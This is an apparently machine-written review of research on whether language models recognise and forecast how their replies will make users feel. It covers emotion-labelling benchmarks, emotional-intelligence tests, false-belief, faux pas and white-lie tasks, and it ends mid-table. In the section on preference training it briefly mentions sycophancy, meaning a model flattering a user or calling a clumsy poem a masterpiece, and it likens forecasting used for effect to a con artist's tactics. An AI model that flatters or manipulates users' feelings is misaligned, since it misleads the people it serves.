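# Whether language models model the emotional impact of their outputs on people

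## What it means to model one's emotional effect on someone

Large language models are neural networks that produce text, and they run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People bring these chatbots bad medical news, break-ups and first drafts, and the replies are often tactful. Human tact usually involves some idea of how the listener will take a remark. How far anything similar happens in a language model is an open question. The ability at issue is emotional forecasting, which means predicting how a particular person will feel after receiving a particular reply.

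Suppose a user shares a poem she wrote and asks for an opinion. Its rhymes are clumsy and its last line is a cliché. The model praises one image, suggests loosening the rhymes, and does not mention the last line. A thoughtful friend might have given much the same reply, but the friend and the model could have produced it through quite different processes.

### How a model comes to write the reply

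*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) gives the standard formal definition of a language model as a conditional probability distribution, p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁), over the next token given the tokens so far. A token is a word or a piece of one. After "I wrote this poem for my", a model might give a high probability to "mother", a lower one to "class", and a tiny one to almost every other token. To write a reply of any length, the software repeatedly runs the model, picks a token from the distribution and adds it to the text. This process is called next-token prediction.

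The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, developers run the network over a very large collection of mostly human writing and adjust it to give more probability to the token that actually comes next. The result is a base model, which continues documents. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) points out that a base model can already serve as a rudimentary chatbot if developers give it a text laid out as a dialogue with a helpful assistant and let it continue the assistant's part. Most developers then use preference training to adjust the model to favour replies that people, or a second model of people's judgements, rate highly.

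As a language model processes text, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. Researchers can read and change these numbers, so evidence about what a model represents can come from its activations as well as from what it writes.

### Four explanations of a gentle reply

At least four processes could lie behind the reply about the poem. In order of how much they assume about the model:

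1. Gentle wording usually follows when an amateur shares a poem, and the model has learned to produce it. Nothing about this particular user makes any difference.
2. The model picks up from the message how the user feels at present, say that she is nervous, and fits its tone to that.
3. The model also predicts how she would feel after each of several possible replies. A frank verdict would crush her, lavish praise would make her suspicious, and a mild suggestion would leave her encouraged.
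4. The model uses those predictions to choose what to write. Had it predicted different reactions, it would have replied differently.

These can be called habit, recognition, forecast and use. Recognition is an estimate of how likely the user is to have a given feeling now, based on their message. A forecast is an estimate of how likely they are to have that feeling after a reply, based on the message and the reply, made for more than one possible reply. Use means that the choice of reply depends on these estimates. It does not require kindness, since a con artist also chooses words for their expected emotional effect.

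The four processes are not mutually exclusive. A model could rely on habit when writing poems and on a richer process when responding to bereavement, or it could predict its emotional effect on someone without using that prediction in its reply. The reply alone can't show which processes are at work, because we would expect a gentle reply from all four.

To separate recognition from habit, one would keep the request nearly fixed and change what it reveals about the user. For example, a user might share a poem and add either "This took me twenty minutes" or "This took me twenty years." The messages differ by one word, but the second probably comes from someone with far more at stake. A model that responds gently to any poem out of habit would be equally gentle in both cases. The messages need to be nearly identical because emotional words can also trigger habitual responses. If the user mentions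 a funeral, the model will tend to offer condolences whether or not it has worked out anything about her state of mind.

To tell whether a model predicts emotions or only recognizes them, one needs cases where people feel the same now but would feel differently later. Two poets might be equally nervous, but one has a competition deadline at midnight and wants every fault found, while the other has already had the poem engraved on an anniversary present. A frank list of faults would relieve the first and upset the second. A model that detected only their nervousness would have no basis for predicting different reactions. Psychologists make the same distinction when they study people. In *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind*, Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2023) contrast identifying an emotion from someone's expression with predicting how that person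 will react to an event, which can be done before there is any expression to see.

A model might accurately forecast someone's reaction when asked to, yet not use the forecast when writing its replies. Literal theory of mind is correctly saying what another agent thinks or will do, and functional theory of mind is adapting one's own behaviour to it. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), discusses the gap between the two. Showing that a model uses its forecast would require changing the forecast while holding everything else fixed, then checking whether the reply changes. Researchers could try this from outside, by changing a fact about the user that matters only because of how she would react, or from inside, by altering the activations that seem to carry the expected reaction. Asking the model why it was gentle gives much weaker evidence,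 because it could answer "I didn't want to discourage you" simply because such answers usually follow such questions.

All of these comparisons share a difficulty, because a habit can be detailed enough to match any fixed list of test answers.

*Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) distinguishes whether a model gives the same answers as people from whether it reaches them by the same kind of computation. No set of tests will cover every behaviour that understanding other minds makes possible, so the better evidence is success on cases unlike anything in training, together with some examination of the model's activations. Whether a system that passed every such test would *understand* the poet is a separate philosophical dispute.

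### What a forecast has to contain

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, wishes and feelings to other people and to use them to predict what those people will do or feel. Predicting someone's emotions requires this ability because an event alone does not determine how a person will feel. According to appraisal theory, a family of psychological theories dating to the 1960s, an emotion arises from how a person evaluates, or appraises, an event against their goals and beliefs. Hota, Zhang and Jokinen, in *Emotionally Aligned?*, give the example of two sports fans watching the same championship, one sad because his team lost and the other happy because his team won.

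Appraisal theorists break the evaluation into a few variables. Houlihan and colleagues list some of them: whether the person got what she wanted, who caused the event and with what intention, whether she could influence it, and how likely it was. For the poet, the event is the reply. "The rhymes don't work" might disappoint her or give her what she wanted. It might confirm what she already suspected or surprise her, and it will probably hurt less if she thinks she can fix the rhymes.

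To predict another person's emotion, an observer has to make this evaluation from that person's point of view. Ong, Zaki and Goodman (2018), in *Computational Models of Emotion Inference in Theory of Mind*, call this third-person appraisal and write it as P(e | o, b, d), the probability of an emotion given an outcome and the person's beliefs and desires. In an emotional forecast, the outcome o is one's own reply. Houlihan and colleagues divide the process into three steps: the observer infers what the person believes and wants, evaluates the event against those beliefs and desires, and uses the result to predict emotions such as relief or envy. Their model describes how people make such predictions, and they leave open whether the predictions are right.

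Ong and colleagues identify two ways third-person appraisal can go wrong, and both apply to the poem. The observer may attend to features that do not matter to the person, for instance by applying one culture's norms about criticism to a poet from another. Or the observer may attend to the right features but misjudge the person's beliefs and desires. If a model assumed the poet hoped for publication when she wanted company in her grief, its reply could hurt her even if the rest of its reasoning was sound.

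Modelling one's emotional effect on someone falls under cognitive empathy, which means working out what another person feels. Affective empathy means feeling something in response. Howcroft, Benford and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings*, point out that the everyday definition of empathy doesn't clearly separate the two. The friend of an unhappy person may recognise the unhappiness, or may come to share a little of it. People can have difficulty with one kind but not the other. *Large Language Models and Empathy*, a systematic review, describes autistic people as often struggling with cognitive empathy while having normal affective empathy, and people with psychopathy as typically showing the reverse. *Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy* adds a motivational kind, which is concern for the other person's welfare and readiness to act on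 it.

None of the four explanations requires the model to feel anything, since a system without feelings could still forecast a user's feelings accurately. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) use the term "functional emotions" for patterns of behaviour that resemble those of a person influenced by an emotion and that depend on internal representations of emotion concepts. They stress that functional emotions do not imply subjective experience either.

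### What predicting text rewards

The argument that a network trained to predict the next token would learn to represent people's feelings starts from the fact that people write the text, and what they believe, want and feel shapes what they write. Andreas imagines an encyclopedia with three types of author. One type believes a certain set of propositions, another believes a different set, and the third believes everything in both. The encyclopedia as a whole contradicts itself, but a single author writes each article. To predict an article well, a network has to infer the author's type from the first few sentences, because the type determines what can plausibly come next and the text doesn't label it.

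The same reasoning applies to character and feeling as well as belief. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) hypothesizes that inferring a speaker's persona makes the speaker easier to predict, because a persona consists of traits and values that stay constant across the speaker's writing. Sofroniew and colleagues apply the point to emotion. A frustrated customer phrases things differently from a satisfied one, and a desperate character makes different choices from a calm one. Marks and colleagues compare the pretrained model to an author who must model the characters' psychology. In their example, Linda asks David for a job reference without knowing that he wants the job himself, and how the story continues depends on what each of them knows and wants.

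This is a reason the network might learn to track feelings, but not evidence that it does. If a shallow cue predicts the next words equally well, training doesn't favor tracking feelings over using the cue. Andreas also cautions that his picture of authors acting on beliefs and desires simplifies real text, some of which is written out of emotion and some with no particular intention.

Pretraining rewards some forecasting of emotional effects. In some forum threads, someone posts a poem, someone else calls it doggerel, and the poet answers. A network can more easily predict the poet's answer if it represents how the insult affected the poet. But the insult is text that someone else has already written. When the network predicts the critic's post, its score depends only on whether it matches what the critic wrote. If the critic was cruel, training rewards the network for predicting cruelty,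 regardless of how the post hurt the poet.

*How LLMs are and are not myopic*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, calls this property of training consequence-blindness. The training text already exists, so nothing the network predicts can change what follows. The essay distinguishes this from an inability to look ahead. Considering the opponent's reply helps a network predict chess games, because the player it is predicting considered it too. By the same logic, predicting a tactful critic may require working out how the poet would take each possible remark. The network might then forecast the poet's reaction as part of simulating a critic who does so. It might equally make no forecast, if the usual phrases of tactful critics are predictable enough without one. The essay also notes that consequence-blindness weakens when the training data include text that models wrote, because the data are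 then no longer independent of the model's own behaviour.

A network that has learned which reactions usually follow which remarks may still not have learned what effect its own remarks would have. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) describes how a model trained on records of others' behaviour can treat its own actions as evidence about the world. After producing the sentence "Cheeseburgers are on the menu", it continues as if this were information it had received. The same problem might arise with the poem. People who give blunt verdicts often know the poet and are blunt because they know she can take it, so bluntness and calm reactions go together in the text even though the bluntness did not cause the calm. A network that learned this pattern would predict that a fragile stranger would take a blunt verdict well.

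*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) proves that retraining a model on feedback from its own actions removes this kind of error. The model chose those actions without the hidden knowledge, so that knowledge no longer links action and outcome in the new data. For emotional replies, the relevant feedback would be how users felt after reading them.

Preference training supplies related feedback, since people judge the model's own replies and their judgements change the model. Unlike pretraining, it therefore rewards the network for choosing words that have a certain effect on someone. But that person may be a paid rater who has never written a poem, and a high rating doesn't show that a poet would feel encouraged. The network could also earn the rating by learning a better habit, without forecasting the effect of its reply. Sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with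 or flattery of the user, doesn't establish forecasting either, since a model could have come to call the clumsy poem a masterpiece by any of the four routes.

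## Recognising and predicting emotions from text

In most tests of emotional ability in language models, a researcher gives the model a short text, asks about the feelings of someone in it, and compares the response with an answer key. The model may have to name an emotion, rate its strength, or answer a question from an emotional-intelligence test that psychologists wrote for people. How informative a high score is depends largely on whether the answer key is based on the report of the person who had the feeling, the judgement of other readers, or a psychological theory.

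### Naming the emotion

In one Reddit post, the writer has just won a part in a film and worries that the director will find out about their lack of acting experience. The post begins with "Feeling", followed by a blank where the writer had put an emotion. The model has to supply the missing word, which is "afraid".

The item comes from EXPRESS, a dataset of about 33,700 posts. In *Fluent but Unfeeling*, Shu, Joshi and colleagues (2025) built it by searching for phrases such as "I feel" and removing the emotion word that came next, so the correct answer is the writer's own word for the emotion. In thirteen of the fourteen earlier datasets they list, crowdworkers, trained annotators or experts instead judged which emotion each text expressed.

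The simplest score is the share of blanks in which the model's word exactly matches the writer's. This counts "furious" as wrong when the writer put "angry", so Shu and colleagues added a looser score. They gave each word ten yes-or-no values, eight for basic emotions such as fear and joy and two for positive and negative sentiment, and counted a match when all ten agreed.

Without worked examples, the fourteen models tested, the newest from 2024, matched the exact word in 5% to 32% of cases and the ten values in 10% to 39%. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, scored 31% and 39%. Showing it four similar posts with their answers raised these scores to 36% and 44%. Most models did worse when asked to reason step by step before answering.

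GPT-4o did no better at getting the exact word right than RoBERTa, a 2019 network with only 125 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). RoBERTa was trained to fill in blanks and cannot hold a conversation. If such a small network can do as well, the exact-word score probably depends a good deal on knowing which words people tend to use in which sentences, which is closer to habit than to recognition in the terms of the poem example.

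Many of the errors were close to the correct label. The better models wrote "grateful" for "thankful" and used "anxious" and "frustrated" for feelings that people described in more varied ways. They also tended to choose milder words, such as "angry" for "furious" and "afraid" for "terrified". Such an error is minor in a labelling task but could matter a lot in a reply.

Shu and colleagues then took 213 posts on which GPT-4o and the writer disagreed even by the ten-value measure, and asked three emotion researchers which word fitted better without telling them who had chosen each one. The experts preferred GPT-4o's word 97 times and the writer's 89 times, by majority vote. They also disagreed a good deal among themselves, with a kappa of 0.21, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. An expert reader can evidently be satisfied with a model's answer even when it isn't what the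 writer reported feeling.

### Rating the intensity

Ogg, Ashcraft and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli*, asked models to rate single words such as "respectful" for happiness, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). They used published collections of words and pictures that large groups of people had already rated. They ran each of five models twenty times and correlated the model's average rating for each item with the human average.

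The agreement was close, with GPT-4o's correlations on words ranging from 0.89 to 0.93 across happiness, sadness, anger, fear and disgust. The correlation was 0.90 for valence (how pleasant something is) and 0.79 for arousal (how stirring it is). This is good evidence that the model has learned the emotional associations of words. But the test leaves out most of what makes emotions hard to predict, because rating a single word doesn't involve a person's goals or beliefs.

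Hota and colleagues tested language models on eleven vignettes of 100 to 200 words, each written to evoke a particular emotion. In an earlier study, 106 people had read and rated the vignettes. Seven targeted basic emotions such as joy, boredom and shame, and four targeted negative emotions that are easier to confuse with one another (anxiety, despair, irritation and rage). The models rated how strongly each story would evoke each emotion on a scale from 0 to 1, and in a separate task picked the single best emotion label.

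The score is R², the share of the variation in people's answers that the model's answers account for. A value of 1 means perfect linear agreement and 0 means none. For the labelling task, R² compares how often the model picked each label over ten runs with how often people did.

| Model | Rating basic emotions | Choosing a basic emotion | Rating negative emotions | Choosing a negative emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
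| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| LLaMA 3.2 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| Phi-4 | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4.5 | not tested | not tested | 0.53 | 0.07 |
| GPT-4o | not tested | not tested | 0.61 | 0.00 |

All four models in the first column tracked the strength of basic emotions fairly well. They were much worse at choosing among the negative ones, and only Phi-4 came close to people's pattern of choices. Hota and colleagues attribute the drop to a lack of appraisal reasoning. Despair and irritation are both unpleasant, but they differ in how the person evaluates the situation, for instance whether anything can still be done about it.

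That may be right, but the table doesn't establish it. Gemma 3 rated the basic emotions about as well as any other model but also scored 0.00 when choosing among them, so some of the trouble seems to come from having to pick one label. Only four stories target the confusable emotions, so misreading one can change a score a lot. R² can also overstate a model's accuracy, because it rewards ratings that rise and fall with people's, whatever their level. GPT-4o scored 0.61 even though it overestimated the intensity of the negative emotions in every story.

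### Emotional-intelligence tests

Psychologists measure emotional intelligence in people partly with multiple-choice tests. In one item, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker decides whether he is most likely to feel joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. The intended answer is relief, because appraisal theory links relief to the end of something unwanted. Other items test judgment about what to do. In one, Surbhi starts a job where nobody is friendly, and the test-taker picks the most effective of four responses, such as making an effort to talk to people or looking for a different job. A panel of experts determined the correct answers for these items.

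In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave five such tests to six models, including ChatGPT-4, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3, ten times each. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for the people in the tests' original validation studies, most of them university students. The models scored higher on every test, including the one that includes Alfonso (78% against 60%) and a test of blended emotions (85% against 67%).

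The widest gaps, of thirty points each, were on two workplace tests. The comparison with people needs care, because on one of these tests people scored only slightly above chance. A typical item describes a boss who complains about your neglected projects just after you have finished an important one. Test-takers choose two of four thoughts, of which two are healthy, such as recalling the client's praise, and two are unhealthy, such as deciding that the boss is always unfair. Each healthy thought chosen earns half a point, so someone who picked at random would average 50%. People averaged 56% and the models 86%.

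People did barely better than chance, but the instructions ask which thoughts the test-taker *would* have, so someone who truthfully admits to brooding loses points. A model has no such habits to report and can pick the options that sound wise. Part of the gap may therefore arise because people describe their habits candidly while models choose good advice. Schlegel and colleagues similarly observe that people often handle emotional situations less well than they could.

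Memory is another possible explanation, since full item lists for some of the tests are available online, but it probably doesn't fully explain the results. When the researchers had ChatGPT-4 write new versions of all five tests, including the answer keys, 467 people found them about as hard overall as the originals. Separate raters judged that 88% of the new scenarios did not closely resemble any of the old ones. Difficulty varied by test, and people got 93% on the new version of the test with Surbhi in it, against 69% on the original. Still, a model that can write workable scenarios and identify the right answers has general knowledge of which feelings go with which circumstances.

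It is less clear that predicting emotions from text is a distinct skill. Paech (2023) introduced EQ-Bench, in which models read a dialogue and predict how intensely its characters feel certain emotions. Across models, scores on its 60 questions correlated at 0.97 with scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam in academic subjects, so EQ-Bench may measure little beyond general ability. The current version, EQ-Bench 3, instead tests models' own replies in difficult role-plays, which a second model judges on criteria such as empathy and how well the message suits its audience. The ranking reflects the judge's preferences, and no human recipient reports how the replies made them feel.

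### The average reader and the particular person

Ogg and colleagues compared average model ratings with average human ratings. Averaging hides the differences between people, so the comparison doesn't show how well a model matches any one person's ratings, which matters because a chatbot talks to one person at a time.

A model can predict average ratings perfectly and still predict an individual's ratings much less well. Suppose someone's rating of an event is *m* + *d*, where *m* is the average rating for that event and *d* is this person's departure from it, and that *m* and *d* vary independently and by the same amount from event to event. If a model predicted every *m* exactly, its correlation with any one person's ratings would be 1/√2, or about 0.71, and it would account for only half of the variation in them. Running the model many times doesn't account for the other half. Ogg and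 colleagues found that repeated runs of a model varied less than people's ratings did, on every scale.

The natural way to find out which emotions a text expresses is to ask the person who wrote it. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected 729 posts from 123 social media users, who marked every emotion each of their own posts expressed from a list of 27 plus "neutral". Six strangers then labelled each post from the same list. Three shared the writer's age group, gender and race, and three differed on at least two of these. Five models from 2023 and 2024 also labelled every post.

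Li and colleagues scored the labels with F1, which combines precision (the share of a reader's or model's labels that the author had also chosen) and recall (the share of the author's labels that the reader or model found). A perfect score is 1. With labels pooled by majority vote within each group, dissimilar readers scored 0.28, similar readers 0.32 and the models 0.40. The models scored higher than similar readers because they found more of the author's emotions, with a recall of 0.50 against 0.29. Precision was 0.38 for both groups.

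The models thus recognised strangers' emotions better than other people did, but still did so poorly. Both models and people did well when a post contained a word like "happy" or a "thank you", and found posts with fewer cues harder. One author introduced a pet dove called Toki and labelled the post with love, excitement and optimism, which nobody could infer from the text with much confidence. Other authors chose "neutral" for posts full of emotional language. Some of these labels may have been careless, but Li and colleagues kept the doubtful ones because no outsider can check them. Telling the models the author's age, gender and race made almost no practical difference.

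An observer's errors can also be systematic. Psychologists have found that people tend to empathise less with members of other social groups. If the people who label a dataset underestimate the feelings of people in other groups, the average label will contain that error, and a model that matches the average perfectly will repeat it.

*Language Models Predict Empathy Gaps Between Social In-groups and Out-groups* (Hou, Daumé and Rudinger, 2025) tested four models for this pattern. The researchers gave each model a persona, such as "a white person", and a short account of someone else's emotional experience, such as feeling sad after a string of job rejections. The model then predicted the strength of the emotion on a scale from 0 to 100. Across 6,050 such events, the researchers varied only the race or ethnicity, nationality or religion of the persona and of the person in the account.

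The gap is the average prediction when the two shared a group minus the average when they did not, divided by the standard deviation across all pairings. For Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, the gap was 1.73 for race or ethnicity, 2.40 for nationality and 1.97 for religion. The race or ethnicity gap equals roughly 27 points on the 100-point scale for identical events. The larger Llama-3.1-70B showed much smaller gaps of 0.66 for race or ethnicity and 0.33 for nationality, and a slightly negative gap for religion.

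The observer's identity doesn't affect what the person in the account felt, so accurate estimates of that feeling would not vary with it. The models' estimates did vary, as one would expect from a system that has learned how observers write about one another. However, Hou and colleagues compared the models' predictions only with each other, not with human ratings. Chatbots also don't normally answer as a member of a particular group, so the study doesn't show that they underrate anyone's feelings in ordinary use.

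### Newer models in real conversations

The models in these studies date from early 2025 or before, so their exact scores are now mostly of historical interest. *AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models, most of them much newer, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It used conversations instead of stories and posts. Eleven adults held 200 conversations with chatbots on assigned topics such as money, friends and hobbies, and tagged shifts in their own mood as they went, using twenty words from a standard questionnaire. Each tested model later read the transcripts turn by turn, without seeing later turns, and predicted the tags.

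Ten of the eleven models had an F1 between 0.133 and 0.141, and the oldest-generation model, Qwen 2.5 72B, had 0.106. With partial credit for words of similar meaning, the best score was 0.278. Exact matching is a strict standard, since participants decided which moments to tag and chose between similar words such as "jittery" and "nervous". People might not have done better than the models, since human readers also did badly against authors' own labels in the study by Li and colleagues. But these results are far below the 81% on emotional-intelligence tests, and the main difference is that the correct answers here come from a particular person in the middle of a conversation.

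According to the project's plain-language summary, *How Well Do LLMs Understand Emotions?*, the models were less accurate about participants with diagnoses of anxiety, depression, autism or ADHD. Only five participants reported any diagnosis, which is too few to support conclusions about those groups, but the result is a reason to study them further.

Lubrano and colleagues also asked the models to predict which reply a participant would prefer. The three candidates at each turn were the chatbot's original reply, a second one it wrote after learning the participant's preferences, and one the participant drafted. Guessing would get half of the pairwise comparisons right. Scores on AttuneBench's *Leaderboard* range from 45.0% for Qwen 2.5 72B to 64.6% for Claude Opus 4.7.

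Models that were better at recognising emotions were not necessarily better at predicting what a person would like to hear. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best partial-credit score for emotions but was at chance on preferences, with 50.3%. The models differed little on mood tags but clearly on preferences.

The preference scores have a separate complication, because one of the three candidates is the participant's own draft, which participants presumably tended to like. A model that could identify the human-written text and ranked it first would score well even if it couldn't infer what the person needed.

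### Events in stories and replies in conversation

Apart from predicting a preferred reply, nearly all the items in this literature concern an event in a story or a feeling the writer already has. A reply is also an event, so a model that can predict Alfonso's relief has some of the ability it would need to predict a user's relief at a reply. The Alfonso item requires prediction, not just recognition, because it describes no expression or behaviour that would reveal the relief.

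But the item includes information that a conversation usually lacks. It describes the supervisor as unpleasant, which nearly states what Alfonso wanted. A poet who shares her work with a chatbot may never say what kind of answer she wants, and the model would have to infer it from a few lines. The event in Alfonso's case is also fixed, while a model choosing a reply would have to compare several replies it has not yet written.

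Some emotional-intelligence items ask for a response to another person. In one, a colleague who has just lost his job starts crying ten minutes before your meeting, and the five options range from listening until he calms down to asking him to come along and plan the handover. Models averaged 75% on this test and people 45%. The answer key comes from a theory of conflict management that specifies when to accommodate, compromise, compete, collaborate or avoid. Someone who had learned the theory's rules could answer correctly without considering how the colleague would feel after each response. Because the colleague is fictional, the answers can't be checked against his actual feelings.

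AttuneBench has real recipients, and its models also predicted each participant's mood at the end of the conversation. But they made these predictions after reading the whole exchange, including the participant's replies to the chatbot. The preference task compares different replies at the same moment, as a test of forecasting would need to, but it records which reply a person prefers rather than how the reply makes them feel. A person may prefer the honest reply and still feel worse after reading it.

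## Theory-of-mind tests and what they leave out

To predict how a reply will make someone feel, a model needs some grasp of what that person believes and wants. Developmental psychologists have tested this ability in children since the 1980s, and researchers now give the same tests, or adapted versions, to language models. Most of the questions are about where someone believes an object is. A few are about remarks that hurt people, which is closer to the poet's case.

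### False beliefs

In the classic false-belief test, Sally puts a toy on top of a bed and leaves the room. Anne then hides the toy under the bed. The experimenter asks a child where Sally will look first when she comes back. Sally didn't see Anne move the toy, so she still believes it is on top of the bed and will look there. Most children under about four and a half say she will look under the bed, where the toy is. To answer correctly, one has to distinguish where Sally believes the toy is from where it actually is.

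In 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that language models could pass tests of this kind. Ullman (2023) discusses one of the items in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*. In it, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and reads the label, but can't see inside. Kosinski gave the story to GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, and measured the probabilities of the next word. After "She believes that the bag is full of", the probability was 99% for "chocolate" and 0% for "popcorn". When the story continued by describing Sam's delight at finding the bag, the probabilities were 82% for "chocolate" and 14% for "popcorn". This second result involves a feeling as well as a belief, since Sam is pleased about chocolate that isn't there.

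Kosinski later compared eleven models with children, using forty newly written items. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do.

Ullman replied by changing the stories slightly. If the bag is transparent, Sam can see the popcorn and the label shouldn't fool her, but GPT-3.5 still answered as if it did. Ullman took such failures as a sign that passing the original tests did not reflect theory of mind. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) altered the transparent-container story step by step to find out what went wrong. They found that models often failed to infer that someone who sees a transparent container knows what is in it, which is partly a gap in common sense about containers.

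Models now pass the Sally story easily, so it has lost most of its value as a test. In *Language Models Might Not Understand You*, Getachew and Saparov (2025) found that GPT-4 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 answered it correctly every time. On randomly generated stories of the same length about people moving between rooms, GPT-4 scored 75% and DeepSeek-R1 scored 87%. Twelve students averaged 96% on stories from the same generator.

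Getachew and Saparov also tested models on stories of 100 events with questions about nested beliefs, such as where Bob thinks Charlie thinks Alice is. GPT-5.4, released about three years after GPT-4, differed from it by only 9% on these questions. The length of the stories explains some of the difficulty but probably not all of it, because most models did better on a question that depended on the same events but didn't mention anyone's beliefs.

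Even a correct answer may come from a mechanism that isn't specific to minds. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) studied how Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized open model, solves false-belief items. They found a group of attention heads (components that carry information between positions in a text) that track whether a representation differs from the current state of the world. The representation can be Sally's belief, but the same pattern appeared with outdated photographs and with a symbolic task that uses no natural language. Sahin and colleagues leave open whether the model also has computations specific to beliefs. Since the mechanism they found also applies to photographs, which have no feelings, it could detect Sam's mistake about the bag without indicating how she will feel when she opens it.

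### Faux pas

A faux pas test uses stories in which someone may have said something tactless. For example, Tom visits his colleague Ana's new flat, points at a painting in the hall and says, "You should get the landlord to take that awful thing down." Ana painted it. The test-taker has to say whether anyone said something they shouldn't have, what it was, and whether Tom knew that Ana had painted the picture.

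To answer all of this, a reader has to connect Tom's words, Tom's knowledge and Ana's feelings. The remark hurts Ana because she made the painting, but Tom isn't being cruel, because he doesn't know that. If Ana's landlord had painted it, the same words might have amused her. The Sally story only requires the reader to connect what Sally saw with what she believes.

One can think of a faux pas as a wrong prediction about how a remark will make someone feel, made because the speaker lacked a fact. A white lie also depends on a prediction, since the speaker expects the truth to hurt and says something else. Of the standard theory-of-mind tests, those using faux pas and white lies therefore come closest to testing whether a model anticipates the effect of a reply.

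Strachan and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's LLaMA2-70B a set of theory-of-mind tests and compared their results with those of a large sample of people. GPT-4 did better than people at recognising irony, interpreting hints and explaining odd behaviour in stories. It failed only the faux pas test, on which LLaMA2-70B, otherwise the weakest model, did better than people.

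Follow-up experiments reversed the apparent ranking. GPT-4 had mostly failed the question about what the speaker knew because it answered that it couldn't tell from the story. When the researchers asked instead whether it was *more likely* that the speaker knew or didn't know, GPT-4 chose correctly, so its problem had been a reluctance to commit to an answer. LLaMA2-70B's success, as *Redefining Cognitive Domains in the Era of ChatGPT* also notes, may have come from a bias towards answering that people don't know, which is correct in every faux pas.

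Another study of the same generation of models, *Applied Theory of Mind and Large Language Models* (2026), reports that GPT-4 detected 92% of faux pas, compared with 95% for neurotypical adults. GPT-3.5 detected 84% in English and 80% in German. Models that are now several generations old could thus recognize most blunders when they read about someone else making them.

Avoiding a blunder is harder to test. The reader of the story learns that Ana painted the picture, but a chatbot about to make a faux pas is in Tom's position and lacks the key fact. If the poet has already had her poem engraved and hasn't mentioned it, the model can't deduce this from her message. It would have to recognize that something like this might be true, and either ask or choose words that would be safe either way.

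### White lies

In a story from a 1990s psychological test, Helen hopes for a rabbit, but her parents give her encyclopedias. She tells them it's just what she wanted. Someone who understands the story can say both that her statement is false and that she made it to spare her parents' feelings.

Liu, Pretty and colleagues (2025) built 100 conversations around lies like Helen's for *TactfulToM*. They outlined each lie by hand and had GPT-4o write the dialogue. Characters leave the conversation and return, so an accomplice may hear the truth and the reason for the lie while the person being lied to hears only the lie. Nine models from 2024 and early 2025 answered questions about who knew what, whether a statement was true and why the speaker made it.

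Twelve people answered a sample of the questions and scored above 85% on every type, so they must have answered both the true-or-false question and the question about motive correctly at least 70% of the time. The best models did so less than half the time.

The detailed results suggest that models relied on explicit contradictions. DeepSeek-V3 judged whether a statement was true with 79% accuracy when the conversation contained a fact that contradicted it. Accuracy fell to 35% when the model had to infer the truth from the speaker's motive. Models did best on familiar falsehoods, such as telling a child that Santa is real.

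DeepSeek-V3 was right 75% of the time when it picked the speaker's motive from a list, but it scored only 26% to 36% when it had to write the motive itself. This drop is harder to interpret because Liu and colleagues scored each written answer by finding the listed option it most resembled. A good answer in unusual words could match the wrong option, and the three matching methods they used gave different results. People answered only the multiple-choice version, so nobody knows how far their scores would have dropped.

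TactfulToM also requires less prediction than its subject suggests. An accomplice learns the reason for the lie during the conversation, so a model can often find the motive in the text without having to predict that the truth would hurt. In every item, the model explains a lie that somebody else has told, which is a different task from deciding what to tell the parents.

### Predicting a partner and responding to one

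Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models*, argue that most of the field's tests are undermined by the difference between predicting what someone will do and using that prediction. People who can make such predictions generally use them when they act, so psychologists can test the prediction alone. A language model can predict correctly but fail to use the prediction. Riemer and colleagues introduced the term literal theory of mind for the ability to predict, and functional theory of mind for the ability to act on the prediction.

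They measure each separately. In their experiments, the literal score is the share of a partner's moves that the model predicts correctly. The functional score is regret, which is the reward the model missed by not making the best possible response to this particular partner. Over *T* rounds,

regret = Σₜ (r*ₜ − rₜ),

where rₜ is the model's reward in round *t* and r*ₜ is the reward from the best response.

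In a simple case, the model plays 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against a partner who makes the same move every time, say rock. A win is worth 1 point, a draw 0 and a loss −1. Always playing paper would earn 1 point per round, while mixing the three moves evenly earns 0 on average, so its regret (the shortfall from the best strategy) is 1 per round.

| Player | Partner's moves predicted | Regret per round | Regret per round if it had acted on its predictions |
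|---|---|---|---|
| Simple table-based learner | 97.4% | 0.083 | 0.039 |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 96.8% | 0.971 | 0.048 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.542 | 0.050 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled 32B version | 63.7% | 0.074 | 0.544 |

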